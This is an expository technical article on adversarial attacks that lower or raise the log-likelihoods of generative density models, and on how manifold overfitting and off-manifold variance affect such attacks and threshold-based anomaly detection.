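# Attacks on the log-likelihood of generative models, and off-manifold variance as a defence

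## Density models, thin data and what a likelihood adversary does

A generative model is a statistical model, now usually a neural network, that learns the distribution of a collection of examples, such as photographs. Many generative models can produce new examples and also take any input and return its log-likelihood, a number that measures how densely the model concentrates probability around that input. Engineers use this number to decide whether an input is ordinary or strange, so an adversary can benefit from finding inputs for which it is badly wrong, such as a normal photograph with a very low log-likelihood or a patch of noise with a very high one. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) showed that such inputs exist for well-known models.

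The adversary's success depends largely on geometry. Images occupy almost none of the space of possible inputs and lie near a surface of much lower dimension within it. A model's density can fall quickly or slowly as an input moves away from that surface, and controlling this rate is a possible defence. Researchers have studied parts of the problem under headings such as adversarial robustness, the detection of unusual inputs and the geometry of generative models, but the subject as a whole has no settled name.

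### Densities and log-likelihoods

Take a single measurement x that scatters around a mean μ with standard deviation s. Its Gaussian density is

p(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2s²) / (s√(2π)).

A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, because only the total area under its curve has to equal 1. The probability that x falls in some interval is the area under the curve over that interval. With s = 1 the curve peaks at about 0.40. With s = 0.01 the curve is a hundred times narrower, so its peak rises to about 40 to keep the same area. Even then, the probability that x falls within 0.001 of the mean is only about 8%.

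The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the density, and its unit is the nat:

log p(x) = −log s − ½ log(2π) − (x − μ)² / 2s².

At the mean this comes to −0.92 nats for s = 1 and +3.69 nats for s = 0.01, so a positive log-likelihood is not unusual. The value also depends on the units. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the log-density falls by about 5.5 nats for every pixel value, although the picture is the same. The first term of the formula raises the log-density as s shrinks, and the last term lowers it with distance from the mean, more steeply when s is small. A step of 0.05 away from the mean reduces the log-density by about a thousandth of a nat when s = 1 and by 12.5 nats when s = 0.01.

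An image with D pixel values is a point in a D-dimensional space, and the density there is probability per unit of D-dimensional volume. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, D is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

### How four kinds of model arrive at a likelihood

A normalizing flow starts from a simple density, usually a Gaussian, and pushes it through an invertible transformation T that a neural network computes. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, give the density of an output x = T(u) by the change-of-variables formula

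p(x) = p_u(u) · |det J_T(u)|⁻¹, where u = T⁻¹(x).

Here p_u is the simple starting density and J_T is the Jacobian, the D × D matrix of partial derivatives of T. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which T expands a tiny volume around u. The probability inside that volume cannot change, so expansion lowers the density and contraction raises it. The likelihood is exact, but u must have as many dimensions as x, so a flow can only contract the directions in which the data hardly vary, not leave them out.

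Variational autoencoders (VAEs) describe each input through a shorter list of hidden numbers z. A decoder network turns z into a distribution over inputs, and the density of x is an integral over every z that might have produced it, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz. For a neural decoder nobody can compute this integral exactly. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z|x) over the likely values of z, and *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives the identity

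ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's proposal is from the correct distribution. It is never negative, so the ELBO (evidence lower bound) never exceeds the true log-likelihood. Averaging over many draws from the encoder gives a closer estimate of the log-likelihood. The identity implies that an adversary can lower the ELBO by finding either an input of low density or one for which the encoder's proposal is far from correct, and the ELBO alone does not show which. *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (2022) argues that no single trained network can give a robust likelihood estimate for inputs unlike its training data.

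Autoregressive models put the pixel values in a fixed order and predict each from the ones before it. The chain rule of probability makes p(x) the product of the D conditional terms p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), so the log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms and can be computed exactly. The networks in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) assign a probability to each value a pixel can take. Their log-likelihood cannot exceed zero because these are probabilities rather than densities.

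Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise from data at many noise levels. This amounts to learning the score function, the gradient of the noisy data's log-density with respect to the input, at each level. Sampling usually follows a random path from noise to image, and the density that this process gives to a particular image can't be computed exactly. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) describes a deterministic path, the probability flow ODE, that has the same distribution as the random process at every noise level when the score function is correct. Following this path from image to noise and adding up the volume changes along the way gives a likelihood, as in a continuous flow. Other methods give a bound. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) note in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* that the choice of method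 can change the result by up to half a bit per dimension. They also trained a network that estimates the log-density in one evaluation. It processed 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while a standard diffusion network needed over three hours, a difference that would matter to an adversary who must evaluate the model hundreds of times.

Bits per dimension, the usual unit for comparing image models, is the negative log-likelihood divided by D and converted from nats to bits:

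bits per dimension = −log p(x) / (D log 2).

Lower values are better. Because the log-likelihood is divided by the number of dimensions, a small difference in bits per dimension can be a large difference in total log-likelihood. On CIFAR-10, one bit per dimension is about 2,130 nats. For models of whole-number pixel values, bits per dimension is the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value, compared with 8 for an uncompressed image.

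Pixel values are whole numbers, and a continuous density can place ever taller spikes on whole numbers. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) therefore warned in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that such a model can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods even on images it has never seen. The standard remedy, dequantization, adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. Theis and colleagues proved that the average log-density of the noisy images is then a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a corresponding discrete model. On CIFAR-10, where lower is better, *PixelCNN++* (2017) reports 2.92 bits per dimension with discrete probabilities and 3.11 with a continuous density and added noise.

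### Data near a surface

Spikes on whole numbers are one example of how a density can grow without limit wherever the data take up no volume. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural data are mostly like this. In its simplest form, it states that the data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface whose dimension d is far below D. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) gives two reasons to believe this of images. Choosing pixels at random will in practice never produce a natural image, so natural images must be very sparse in their space. But one can always deform a natural image slightly and still have a natural image, so natural images form something smooth. The dimension d is the number of independent ways to vary them.

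In d dimensions, the number of data points within a small radius r of a given point grows like rᵈ, so d can be estimated from the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this to estimate a dimension of 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values each at the size they used. The ranges come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours. To check the estimator, they ran it on pictures from an image generator with only ten free inputs, and it gave estimates near ten.

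The gap between d and D is more reliable than any particular estimate of d. For MNIST's digit 1, whose images have 784 pixels, the eight estimators in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gave estimates from about 8 to 85. For photographs of a sculpted face in which only two camera angles and the lighting varied, so that d should be 3, the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26. There may also be more than one manifold, as *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence that different classes of image lie on separate surfaces with different dimensions.

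The most serious challenge comes from Guth and colleagues, who measured dimension around individual images. They add a little Gaussian noise to an image and estimate how much of it an ideal denoiser would leave. The denoiser removes noise that moves the image off the surface but leaves noise along the surface, which looks like legitimate variation, so the remaining error gives the number of directions along the surface. For 64 × 64 greyscale ImageNet images, the estimated dimensions covered almost the whole range up to 4,096 over a wide span of noise levels. A small object on a blank background had few free directions, while a dense texture had nearly all of them. The estimates also changed with the amount of noise, and they caution that the rounding of pixel values limits what can be learned from very small noise.

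This is evidence against natural images lying on a single clean surface of fixed dimension, but not against their being sparse. By the same model's estimate, they occupy roughly 10^−4,670 of the available volume. It seems safest to treat the dimension d as local, depending on the image and the scale.

Suppose the data are points on a circle of radius 1 in a plane, so that D = 2 and d = 1. At each point, the tangent direction runs along the circle and the normal direction points straight in or out. In general, a manifold of dimension d has d tangent directions at each point and k = D − d normal ones. For CIFAR-10, even the highest estimate of d leaves 3,046 normal directions, so a small random change to an image puts, on average, less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold.

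The circle has length but no area, so data exactly on it have no density in the plane in the ordinary sense. A model that gives every point of the plane a density must therefore give the circle some thickness. Say the model spreads its probability evenly around the circle, and lets the distance r from the centre vary as a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance s². Near the circle,

log p ≈ −log(2π) − log(s√(2π)) − (r − 1)² / 2s².

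This s² is the off-manifold variance, the variance that the model assigns to displacements in the normal directions. With s = 0.01, every point on the circle has a log-likelihood of about 1.8 nats. Moving a point 0.05 outwards lowers its log-likelihood by about 12.5 nats, while moving it the same distance along the circle has no effect. In a trained network, s² is rarely a single explicit setting, and it can differ between points and between normal directions. In a flow, it is determined by how strongly T compresses each direction, and in a VAE with a Gaussian decoder, it comes mainly from the decoder's variance. Fitting by maximum likelihood tends to make it very small.

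### The likelihood adversary

A likelihood adversary chooses an input so as to make a model's log-likelihood misleadingly low or high. A lowering attack begins with a real input x and looks for the small change δ that does the most damage:

minimise log p(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The adversary's budget, ε, limits the size of δ, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure that size. Under the maximum norm, a budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 lets every pixel value move by up to 8 levels, which a viewer may barely notice. Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives δ a Euclidean norm of about 443, so a Euclidean budget of 8 is far tighter. In their 2019 study of attacks, Pope and colleagues used the Euclidean norm for theory and the maximum norm for experiments on images.

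A raising attack starts with an input unlike the data, such as random pixels, and searches for changes that make its log-likelihood as high as that of real data. It often needs no budget, because the result doesn't have to resemble an original. But the result must stay unlike the data, because otherwise a search that ended at an ordinary photograph would count as a success.

Both searches take little compute if the adversary has access to gradients. The adversary computes the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that helps, trims the total change back to the budget if there is one, and repeats. Researchers developed this procedure, called projected gradient descent, to attack classifiers, but here it doesn't need a label. An adversary who sees only the log-likelihood can still estimate the gradient by changing one pixel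 value at a time slightly, which takes roughly D evaluations per step.

How large a change in log-likelihood must be to mislead depends on how much log-likelihood varies among real inputs. Across the 64 × 64 ImageNet test images, Guth and colleagues found densities that varied by a factor of about 10^14,000, or roughly 32,000 nats. A drop of a few hundred nats could go unnoticed within that range unless the image was already close to the user's threshold.

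Such limits are the most common way of relying on likelihoods. In anomaly detection, a model learns from normal examples, and the system flags any input whose log-likelihood falls below a set value, called a likelihood threshold. Pope and colleagues give the example of medical imaging, where errors could be fatal. A lowering attack could make a healthy scan look abnormal, and a raising attack could hide an abnormal one. The same rule can filter inputs to another system, such as a classifier that would otherwise confidently label an image that fits none of its classes. Raising attacks are the greater danger to such a filter, since lowering attacks only make it reject legitimate inputs.

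Some classifiers use densities without a threshold. They fit a density p(x|y) for each class y and choose the class with the largest p(x|y) p(y). Lowering the log-likelihood equally under every class doesn't change that choice, so the adversary has to lower it more under the true class than under some other class. This is evidently possible. Pope and colleagues cite work by Fetaya and colleagues (2019) in which even near-optimal class-conditional models remained vulnerable to attack.

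## Why maximum likelihood makes a model too thin across the manifold

Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a density model, adjusts the parameters to make the average log-likelihood of the training data as high as possible. This works well for data that fill some volume. If the data lie on a surface, the average has no maximum, because a model can always raise it by becoming thinner across the surface.

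### A line in the plane

Take points on a horizontal line in the plane, with positions along the line that follow a Gaussian of standard deviation 1. Fit a two-dimensional Gaussian that has the correct spread along the line and a standard deviation s in the normal direction. Every point lies exactly on the line, so the term that penalises distance from it is zero, and the average log-likelihood is

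−log s − log(2π) − ½.

This comes to −2.3 nats for s = 1, 2.3 nats for s = 0.01 and 11.5 nats for s = 10⁻⁶. A smaller s always gives a higher value, so no value of s is best.

With k normal directions, the first term becomes −k log s. For CIFAR-10, where k is at least 3,046 by the estimates above, halving s in every normal direction adds about 2,100 nats, or roughly one bit per dimension, which few other changes to a model could match.

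If the points instead scatter around the line with standard deviation τ, the average log-likelihood is −log s − τ²/2s² plus a constant. This is highest at s = τ, so maximum likelihood doesn't make this Gaussian thinner than the data. But natural images may have hardly any thickness in most directions, and then even the correct s gives a very steep density.

### Collapse onto a point and onto a surface

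Statisticians have long known a version of this failure in which the model collapses onto a single data point. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, use a standard textbook case, an equal mixture of two Gaussians:

p(x) = ½ N(x; 0, I) + ½ N(x; x₁, σ²I).

The first component is broad, and the second is centred on one training point, x₁. As the second component's width σ shrinks, the log-density at x₁ grows like −D log σ. Every other point keeps at least half its density under the broad component, so its log-density falls by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the total loss is about 34,700 nats, and the gain at x₁ exceeds this by the time σ reaches 10⁻⁵. The total likelihood then rises without limit as σ shrinks further, although the model has learned only the location of one image.

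Held-out data reveal this kind of overfitting at once. A new image doesn't coincide with x₁, so the narrow component adds almost nothing to its likelihood, and the held-out likelihood stays low while the training likelihood climbs.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) can collapse onto the whole manifold instead. Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, studied VAEs whose decoder adds Gaussian noise of variance γ in every direction, where γ is learned along with the other parameters and √γ corresponds to s. They proved that, for any γ, some smaller value allows a better optimum, so γ tends to zero unless it has a lower bound. The ELBO then grows without bound, and in the limit the VAE reconstructs every point of the manifold perfectly.

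The rate of growth is the same as in the example of the line. As γ shrinks, the decoder's term in the ELBO grows like −(D/2) log γ, because the noise becomes narrower in all D directions. To keep the reconstructions accurate, the encoder has to specify d hidden numbers more and more precisely, which lowers the ELBO by about −(d/2) log γ. The ELBO therefore grows like −(k/2) log γ, or −k log s, whatever the distribution along the manifold.

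Engineers often avoid the collapse by fixing γ near 1, but Dai and Wipf argue that this contributes to the blurry images VAEs are known for. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. On CIFAR-10, learning γ instead of fixing it improved the FID from 160.5 to 76.7, though on MNIST it made little difference (52.0 against 54.5). So developers have a reason to want a thin model, since it can generate better images.

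### The right surface with the wrong distribution

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues showed in 2022 that the problem isn't specific to VAEs. Their smallest example has data at only two points, −1 with probability 0.3 and +1 with probability 0.7. The model is a mixture of two Gaussians centred on those points, with a shared standard deviation σ. If its weights are badly wrong, at 0.8 and 0.2, its average log-likelihood is 0.58 nats lower than that of a model with the correct weights and the same σ. But reducing the wrong model's σ by 44% makes up the difference, and reducing it further gives the wrong model the higher likelihood.

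In general, a wrong distribution along the manifold lowers the log-likelihood by a fixed number of nats, while making the model thinner raises it without limit and in proportion to k, the number of normal directions. When k is 3,046, reducing s by 3.3% offsets a 100-nat error in the distribution along the manifold.

The manifold overfitting theorem makes this general. Let M be a smooth manifold of dimension d < D, and choose any distribution on M that has a continuous, positive density along it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved that there is a sequence of full-dimensional models, meaning models with an ordinary density over the whole D-dimensional space, with these properties:

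- The models converge to the chosen distribution, so that their samples become indistinguishable from samples of it.
- Their density tends to infinity at every point of M.
- Their density tends to zero at every point outside M and its boundary.

The proof adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the chosen distribution and lets σ go to zero. When σ is small, the density at a point x of M is roughly the density along M times (2πσ²)^(−k/2), and the second factor grows without limit as σ shrinks, whatever the chosen distribution. The original proof required M to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues showed in their 2024 survey that the result holds for all smooth manifolds.

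A likelihood that tends to infinity is therefore no evidence that the model is converging to the distribution of the data, or to any distribution. The likelihood also tends to infinity if the model alternates between two wrong distributions while growing thinner across the manifold at each step.

This seems to contradict the usual justification for maximum likelihood, that it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the model, but that justification requires the divergence to be finite. Here the data all lie on a line in the plane, and a model with an ordinary density in the plane gives any line zero probability. The divergence is therefore infinite for every such model, however good, so minimising it is meaningless.

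The theorem proves that bad sequences exist, but not that training follows them. At any fixed σ, the correct weights in the two-point example still have the highest likelihood, so a perfect optimiser that shrank σ slowly might keep the weights correct throughout. Evidence that real training goes wrong has to come from experiments. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained a VAE on the two-point data, and it gave +1 a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7, even after they rounded its samples to the nearer point. They also trained an energy-based model, which learns a log-density up to an unknown constant, on points that were densest at the right of a circle. The model learned the circle but put the highest density at the top.

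For images, they compared two ways of training similar components. In the first, they trained a VAE as a single model by maximum likelihood, with a normalizing flow as its distribution over the hidden numbers. In the second, they trained the VAE first and then fitted the flow to its hidden numbers, which have few enough dimensions to fill their space. Separate training lowered the FID from 163.2 to 70.3 on MNIST and from 261.8 to 175.1 on CIFAR-10. Dai and Wipf also found that a second VAE improved samples only if they trained it separately. They argue that joint training uses the extra parameters to fit the surface slightly better instead of to learn the distribution along it. FID is an indirect measure, but model size alone can't easily explain these differences.

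### Why held-out likelihood does not reveal it

The standard check for overfitting is to compute the log-likelihood of data that the model has not seen. This check detects the mixture's collapse onto one training image, but it fails to detect manifold overfitting, because new data come from the same manifold as the training data. A model that has become extremely thin around the whole surface gives high density to both held-out and training images. The average log-likelihoods of both sets therefore rise together, and the model appears to generalise very well.

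More data doesn't prevent this failure either. A model needs more capacity to memorise more examples, but to fail in this way it needs only enough capacity to concentrate around the surface, so the failure remains possible even with infinitely many examples. In their 2024 survey, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues therefore advise against using test likelihoods to evaluate models of such data, and recommend sample-based measures instead.

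Practitioners can also miss the warning signs. In *Principal Component Density Estimation for Scenario Generation Using Normalizing Flows*, Cramer, Mitsos and colleagues (2021) discuss an earlier flow by Ge and colleagues for electricity demand, which reached log-densities of about 4,000. Successive demand readings are strongly correlated, so the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, and Cramer and colleagues interpret the figure as a sign that the flow was being fitted to an infinite density. A large log-density alone doesn't prove this, since it also depends on the units and the number of dimensions. The validation loss also indicated strong overfitting, so the flow may have been memorising examples too.

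### Every accurate model has an unstable density

The manifold overfitting theorem leaves open the possibility that some better-behaved sequence of models also reaches the correct distribution. In the 2024 survey, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues closed it with the likelihood instability theorem. Let M be a set that has zero volume, even with its boundary points included, and take a distribution that lies on M and leaves no part of it empty. Consider any sequence of full-dimensional models that converges to this distribution, however one obtained them. Then:

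- Within any distance ε > 0 of any point of M, however small ε is, the highest density that the models reach tends to infinity.
- At almost every point away from M, the density comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again along the sequence, and if it has a limit there, the limit is zero.

The theorem applies even if M isn't a manifold, so images don't have to lie on a single smooth surface. M can consist of several surfaces of different dimensions or have sharp corners.

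The first part follows from comparing probability with volume. Suppose a model puts 99% of its probability within 0.01 of a line segment of length 1 in the plane. That strip, including its rounded ends, has an area of about 0.02, so the density must exceed 48 somewhere inside it. As the model improves, nearly all of its probability has to fit into ever thinner strips, so the density has to grow in proportion.

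The high density need not fall on the data. The survey gives an example in which the data lie on a segment of the horizontal axis and the t-th model spreads its probability evenly over a strip at heights between 1/(t + 1) and 1/t. The strips approach the segment as t grows, so the models converge to the correct distribution. At t = 100, the strip is about 0.01 above the data and has a density of 10,100, while the density on the data is zero. Such a model would produce convincing samples but give every real point a log-likelihood of minus infinity.

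A regularizer, a penalty in training that discourages extreme densities, can't stop the density from blowing up unless it also stops the model from learning the exact distribution of the data. If the penalised model still converges to that distribution, the theorem applies and its density must blow up. If the penalty instead keeps the density below some limit L, a thin region of volume V around M can hold a probability of at most LV. This goes to zero with V, so the model can't concentrate on M and doesn't learn the exact distribution. A limit on the slope of the density also prevents the model from learning it, because the density has to fall from a huge value to nearly zero over a very short distance. A model trained by a method other than maximum likelihood may have no numerical trouble during training, but its density is still unstable if anyone computes it afterwards.

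Both theorems describe limits, and a developer can decide to stop before reaching them. Adding noise or setting a minimum variance keeps the density finite, though the model then learns a slightly thickened distribution instead of the exact one. Dequantization already does this to a small extent. When brightness runs from 0 to 255, the average log-density of properly dequantized images is a lower bound on the logarithm of a probability, as Theis and colleagues showed, so it can't exceed zero. For a CIFAR-10 model with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ceiling is about 17,000 nats. Dequantization therefore limits the collapse, but the model can still become about as thin as the noise, which has a standard deviation of only 0.29 brightness levels.

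### Numerical failures in invertible networks

In a normalizing flow, a thin density requires extreme stretching. The transformation T has to compress the normal directions by a factor of about s, so the flow stretches them by about 1/s when it inverts T to compute a likelihood. The survey cites a result of Cornish and colleagues (2020) which implies that as any flow converges to a distribution on a lower-dimensional manifold, T or its inverse must stretch distances without limit.

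Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, say that a network has an exploding inverse if running it backwards can magnify small differences without limit. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the inverse magnifies the resulting rounding errors, so a network that is invertible in theory no longer recovers its inputs.

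Many flows consist of affine coupling blocks. Each block leaves some of the coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the rest. If ten successive blocks scale the same coordinate by 0.1, two inputs that differed by 1 end up 10⁻¹⁰ apart, and adding the shifts can round that difference away in single-precision arithmetic. Additive blocks, which only shift, have a fixed limit on how much they can stretch or compress. Behrmann and colleagues proved that affine blocks have no such limit over the whole space.

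In one small experiment, an affine network was trained to map points in the plane to targets that lay almost on a line. Running the trained network backwards sent some points far outside the original data. A flow performs the same kind of mapping when it turns a Gaussian into thin data, and computing any likelihood requires running it backwards.

They also tested image models by running inputs through the flow to the Gaussian side and back. Glow, a well-known flow with affine blocks, recovered the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on almost perfectly. The reconstruction error was infinite for every input from three kinds of random noise, for 37% of texture images and for 25% of photographs of places. The likelihood of such an input has no clear meaning, because the change-of-variables formula assumes an invertible transformation. Residual Flow, which limits the stretching in each block, had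 no infinite errors.

Failures can also occur within the data distribution. The researchers used projected gradient descent to search for inputs that flows trained on photographs of faces would reconstruct badly. They kept every change within the range of the dequantization noise, so any input they found was a valid sample of the training distribution. Two affine flows completely failed to reconstruct the altered photographs, which looked the same as the originals.

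These results are only indirect evidence of thinness. When an input can't be recovered after the round trip, the step towards the Gaussian has compressed it too much, whereas a thin density makes that step stretch. Behrmann and colleagues point out that flow training discourages this compression at the training data, because the log-likelihood includes the sum of the logarithms of the stretching factors and falls steeply if any of them nears zero. When they added this objective, with a small weight, to the training of an unstable invertible classifier, its smallest stretching factor rose from about 10⁻¹² to 0.035.

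They also argue that the objective discourages excessive stretching, since it penalises outputs far from the centre of the Gaussian. If the data lie exactly on a surface, this penalty does not limit stretching in directions normal to the surface. A coordinate that is zero for every data point stays zero however much the flow stretches it, so the penalty never grows while the log-likelihood keeps rising.

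Trained flows still stop short of the limit, because a finite network can compress space only by a limited amount. When Cramer and colleagues trained a flow on a one-dimensional set in the plane, its samples were smeared around the set instead of lying on it. So a real model can have a very steep density in some places and leave probability off the manifold in others.

### What thinness offers an attacker

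A smaller s makes a lowering attack more effective. A step of 0.05 off the circle lowers the log-likelihood by 12.5 nats at s = 0.01 and by 1,250 nats at s = 0.001. Making the model ten times thinner raises the average log-likelihood by only 2.3 nats per normal direction, but it makes the drop from a given normal displacement a hundred times larger. Held-out likelihood rises as the model becomes thinner, for as long as the data allow, so a developer who uses it to choose between models will tend to choose one that is easier to attack.

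## How off-manifold variance sets the power of an attack

In the circle example, one point moved a fixed distance in its only normal direction. An image has thousands of normal directions, and real images seldom lie exactly on the surface, so a general account has to allow for both. The calculation is simplest for a flat surface, and most of the result also holds for curved ones.

### Lowering and raising on a flat surface

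Let the data lie near a flat surface of dimension d. Split an input x into its tangent part t, which is its position along the surface, and its normal offset n, the vector of k components that leads from the nearest point of the surface to x. Suppose the model treats the two as independent and gives the offset a Gaussian distribution of variance s² in every normal direction. Then

log p(x) = log p(t) − (k/2) log(2πs²) − |n|² / 2s².

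As long as the density changes more slowly along the surface than across it, a lowering attack does best to lengthen n, from |n| to |n| + ε. This lowers the log-likelihood by

(2ε|n| + ε²) / 2s².

A raising attack that starts at distance h does best to move straight towards the surface. After a step of length ε, for any ε up to h, it has gained

(2hε − ε²) / 2s².

A thin model is stronger against raising attacks, even though both formulas are proportional to 1/s² and a step therefore changes its log-likelihood more. From h = 1, a step of 0.5 gains 3,750 nats at s = 0.01 but leaves the input 1,250 nats below the surface. At s = 0.1 the same step gains only 37.5 nats but leaves the input only 12.5 nats short. The adversary's success depends on the remaining shortfall, which is larger in the thin model. This argument assumes that the density falls away on all sides of the surface, which a trained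 model doesn't guarantee.

### An example with a hundred normal directions

Suppose the surface has k = 100 normal directions, and the data scatter around it with a standard deviation of τ = 0.01 in each. A typical data point is then τ√k = 0.1 from the surface. *Local Averaging Accurately Distills Manifold Structure From Noisy Data* (2025) proves that noisy points near a curved manifold also lie about τ√k from it, with a correction that depends on the curvature.

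An adversary starts from a point on the surface and has a budget of ε = 0.5. If the model has the correct standard deviation, s = 0.01, the log-likelihood drops by 1,250 nats. If the standard deviation is ten times too large, s = 0.1, the log-likelihood drops by 12.5 nats. From a typical data point, at offset 0.1, the drops are 1,750 and 17.5 nats.

Widening lowers the log-likelihood of clean data. The average loss, compared with the correct deviation, is

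(k/2) [log(s²/τ²) + τ²/s² − 1],

which is about 181 nats at s = 0.1, or 1.8 nats per normal direction. Doubling s again to 0.2 costs clean data another 69 nats and cuts the drop to a quarter. The samples also get worse, since a model with s = 0.1 generates points that are typically 1 away from the surface instead of 0.1.

In this example, the best attack does only a little better than a random step. A random step of length 0.5 in the normal directions is nearly perpendicular to the existing offset, so the term 2ε|n| averages to zero. At s = 0.01, the random step lowers the log-likelihood by about 1,250 nats, and the best attack lowers it by 1,750. The attack's relative advantage is greater for short steps. With ε = 0.02, the best attack lowers the log-likelihood by 22 nats and a random step lowers it by 2.

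An attack's advantage over random noise is greater still when the variance differs between directions. Suppose the model has 100 normal directions, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in one and 0.1 in the rest. A step of 0.5 along the thin direction lowers the log-likelihood by 125,000 nats. A random step of the same length has on average only a hundredth of its squared length in that direction, and lowers the log-likelihood by about 1,260 nats. If the data also have a standard deviation of 0.001 in the thin direction, widening the model's to 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood of clean data by only 4 nats. The power of an attack therefore depends on the thinnest direction, not on the average one. Pope and colleagues found that gradient attacks on trained flows did far more damage than uniform noise, as one would expect if such flows have some unusually thin directions.

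### A floor and a ceiling

Increasing s makes a given distance from the surface count less against the density along it. One nat of tangent density makes up for 2s² of squared distance. A larger s doesn't make an attacked input's distance any less unusual compared with clean data. In the example with equal variances, the normal term of the log-likelihood varies among clean data with a standard deviation of about 7 nats at s = 0.01 and 0.07 nats at s = 0.1, so drops of 1,250 and 12.5 nats respectively are both 177 standard deviations.

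This exchange rate is the price of width. Put a likelihood threshold at the log-likelihood of a real point with offset 0.1, and consider an input in a more common part of the surface, where the tangent density is 5 nats higher. The rule accepts this input as long as

|n|² ≤ 0.01 + 10s².

The limit on |n| rises from 0.105 at s = 0.01 to 0.33 at s = 0.1. In 100 dimensions, this roughly threefold increase multiplies the volume of the accepted region by 10⁵⁰, and a raising attack can search all of it.

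So a developer who fears lowering attacks needs a floor on s, and one who fears raising attacks needs a ceiling. Suppose a real point with offset |n| clears the threshold by B nats. It survives every normal step of length ε if

s² ≥ (2ε|n| + ε²) / 2B.

Now suppose the rule should reject everything farther than R from the surface, even where the tangent density is up to Δ nats higher than at the real point. This requires

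s² ≤ (R² − |n|²) / 2(B + Δ).

With |n| = 0.1, ε = 0.5, B = 10 and Δ = 5, the floor on s is 0.132. For R = 1 the ceiling is 0.182, so any s between 0.132 and 0.182 meets both requirements. For R = 0.7 the ceiling is 0.126, which is below the floor, so no value of s meets both.

Another option is to keep the model thin and set the threshold much lower. With s = 0.01 and a threshold 1,750 nats below the typical point, the rule still accepts that point after the attack and rejects any offset beyond 0.601. This is almost ideal, because any rule that accepts the attacked point has to accept an offset of 0.6. But it works only if the model's density is accurate 60 standard deviations from the surface, where there are no data to fit.

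Developers do not usually choose thresholds this way either. They often set one to reject a small share of clean data. If the surface has 20 dimensions and the data follow a Gaussian along it, a threshold that rejects the lowest 1% of clean points is about 19 nats below the average log-likelihood at s = 0.01, and the attack lowers a typical point's log-likelihood by 1,750 nats. In models with large s, the threshold is only about 9 nats below the average, because the normal term hardly varies between clean points. The attack then fails against a typical point only if s is at least 0.14.

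### Curved surfaces

The flat formula holds on curved surfaces too, as long as the thickness is small. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, studied data on a smooth manifold after the addition of Gaussian noise of variance σ². Close to the manifold, as σ goes to zero, the log-density is

−dist² / 2σ² + log p(nearest point) − (k/2) log(2πσ²) + a curvature term.

Here dist is the distance to the manifold, and p is the density along it. The curvature term doesn't depend on σ, so the distance term dominates when σ is small.

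*Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (Chen, Li and Yao, 2026) gives the curvature term explicitly for data spread evenly over a manifold. On the circle of radius 1, this term multiplies the density at distance r from the centre by 1/√r. Moving 0.05 outwards from the circle therefore lowers the log-likelihood by 0.024 nats through curvature, which is negligible beside the 12.5 nats lost through distance at σ = 0.01. The paper's expansion is valid only at distances where each point has a single nearest point on the manifold, which excludes the circle's centre.

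They also show that the second derivatives of the log-density distinguish the normal directions from the tangent ones. The log-density curves downwards at a rate of about 1/σ² along the k normal directions, and the rates along the tangent directions differ from this by an amount of the same order. The density therefore contains the information that an adversary needs.

### Bounds for any smoothed data

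Two bounds hold without any assumption about the shape of the surface, or even that there is one. Take any data distribution and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² in all D directions. The density at x is an average, over the data points y, of

(2πσ²)^(−D/2) exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²).

No data point is closer to x than dist(x, M), where M is the set on which the data lie. Every term in the average is therefore at most as large as the term for a point at that distance, which gives

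p(x) ≤ (2πσ²)^(−D/2) exp(−dist(x, M)² / 2σ²).

This limits every raising attack, however clever the search. If the threshold is a log-likelihood of T, the rule can't accept an input unless

dist(x, M)² ≤ 2σ² [−(D/2) log(2πσ²) − T].

The bound is somewhat loose because it treats all the probability as if it were at the nearest point. For the circle with σ = 0.01 and a threshold at the log-likelihood of a point 0.01 away, the bound guarantees rejection only beyond a distance of 0.035, although the true limit is about 0.01.

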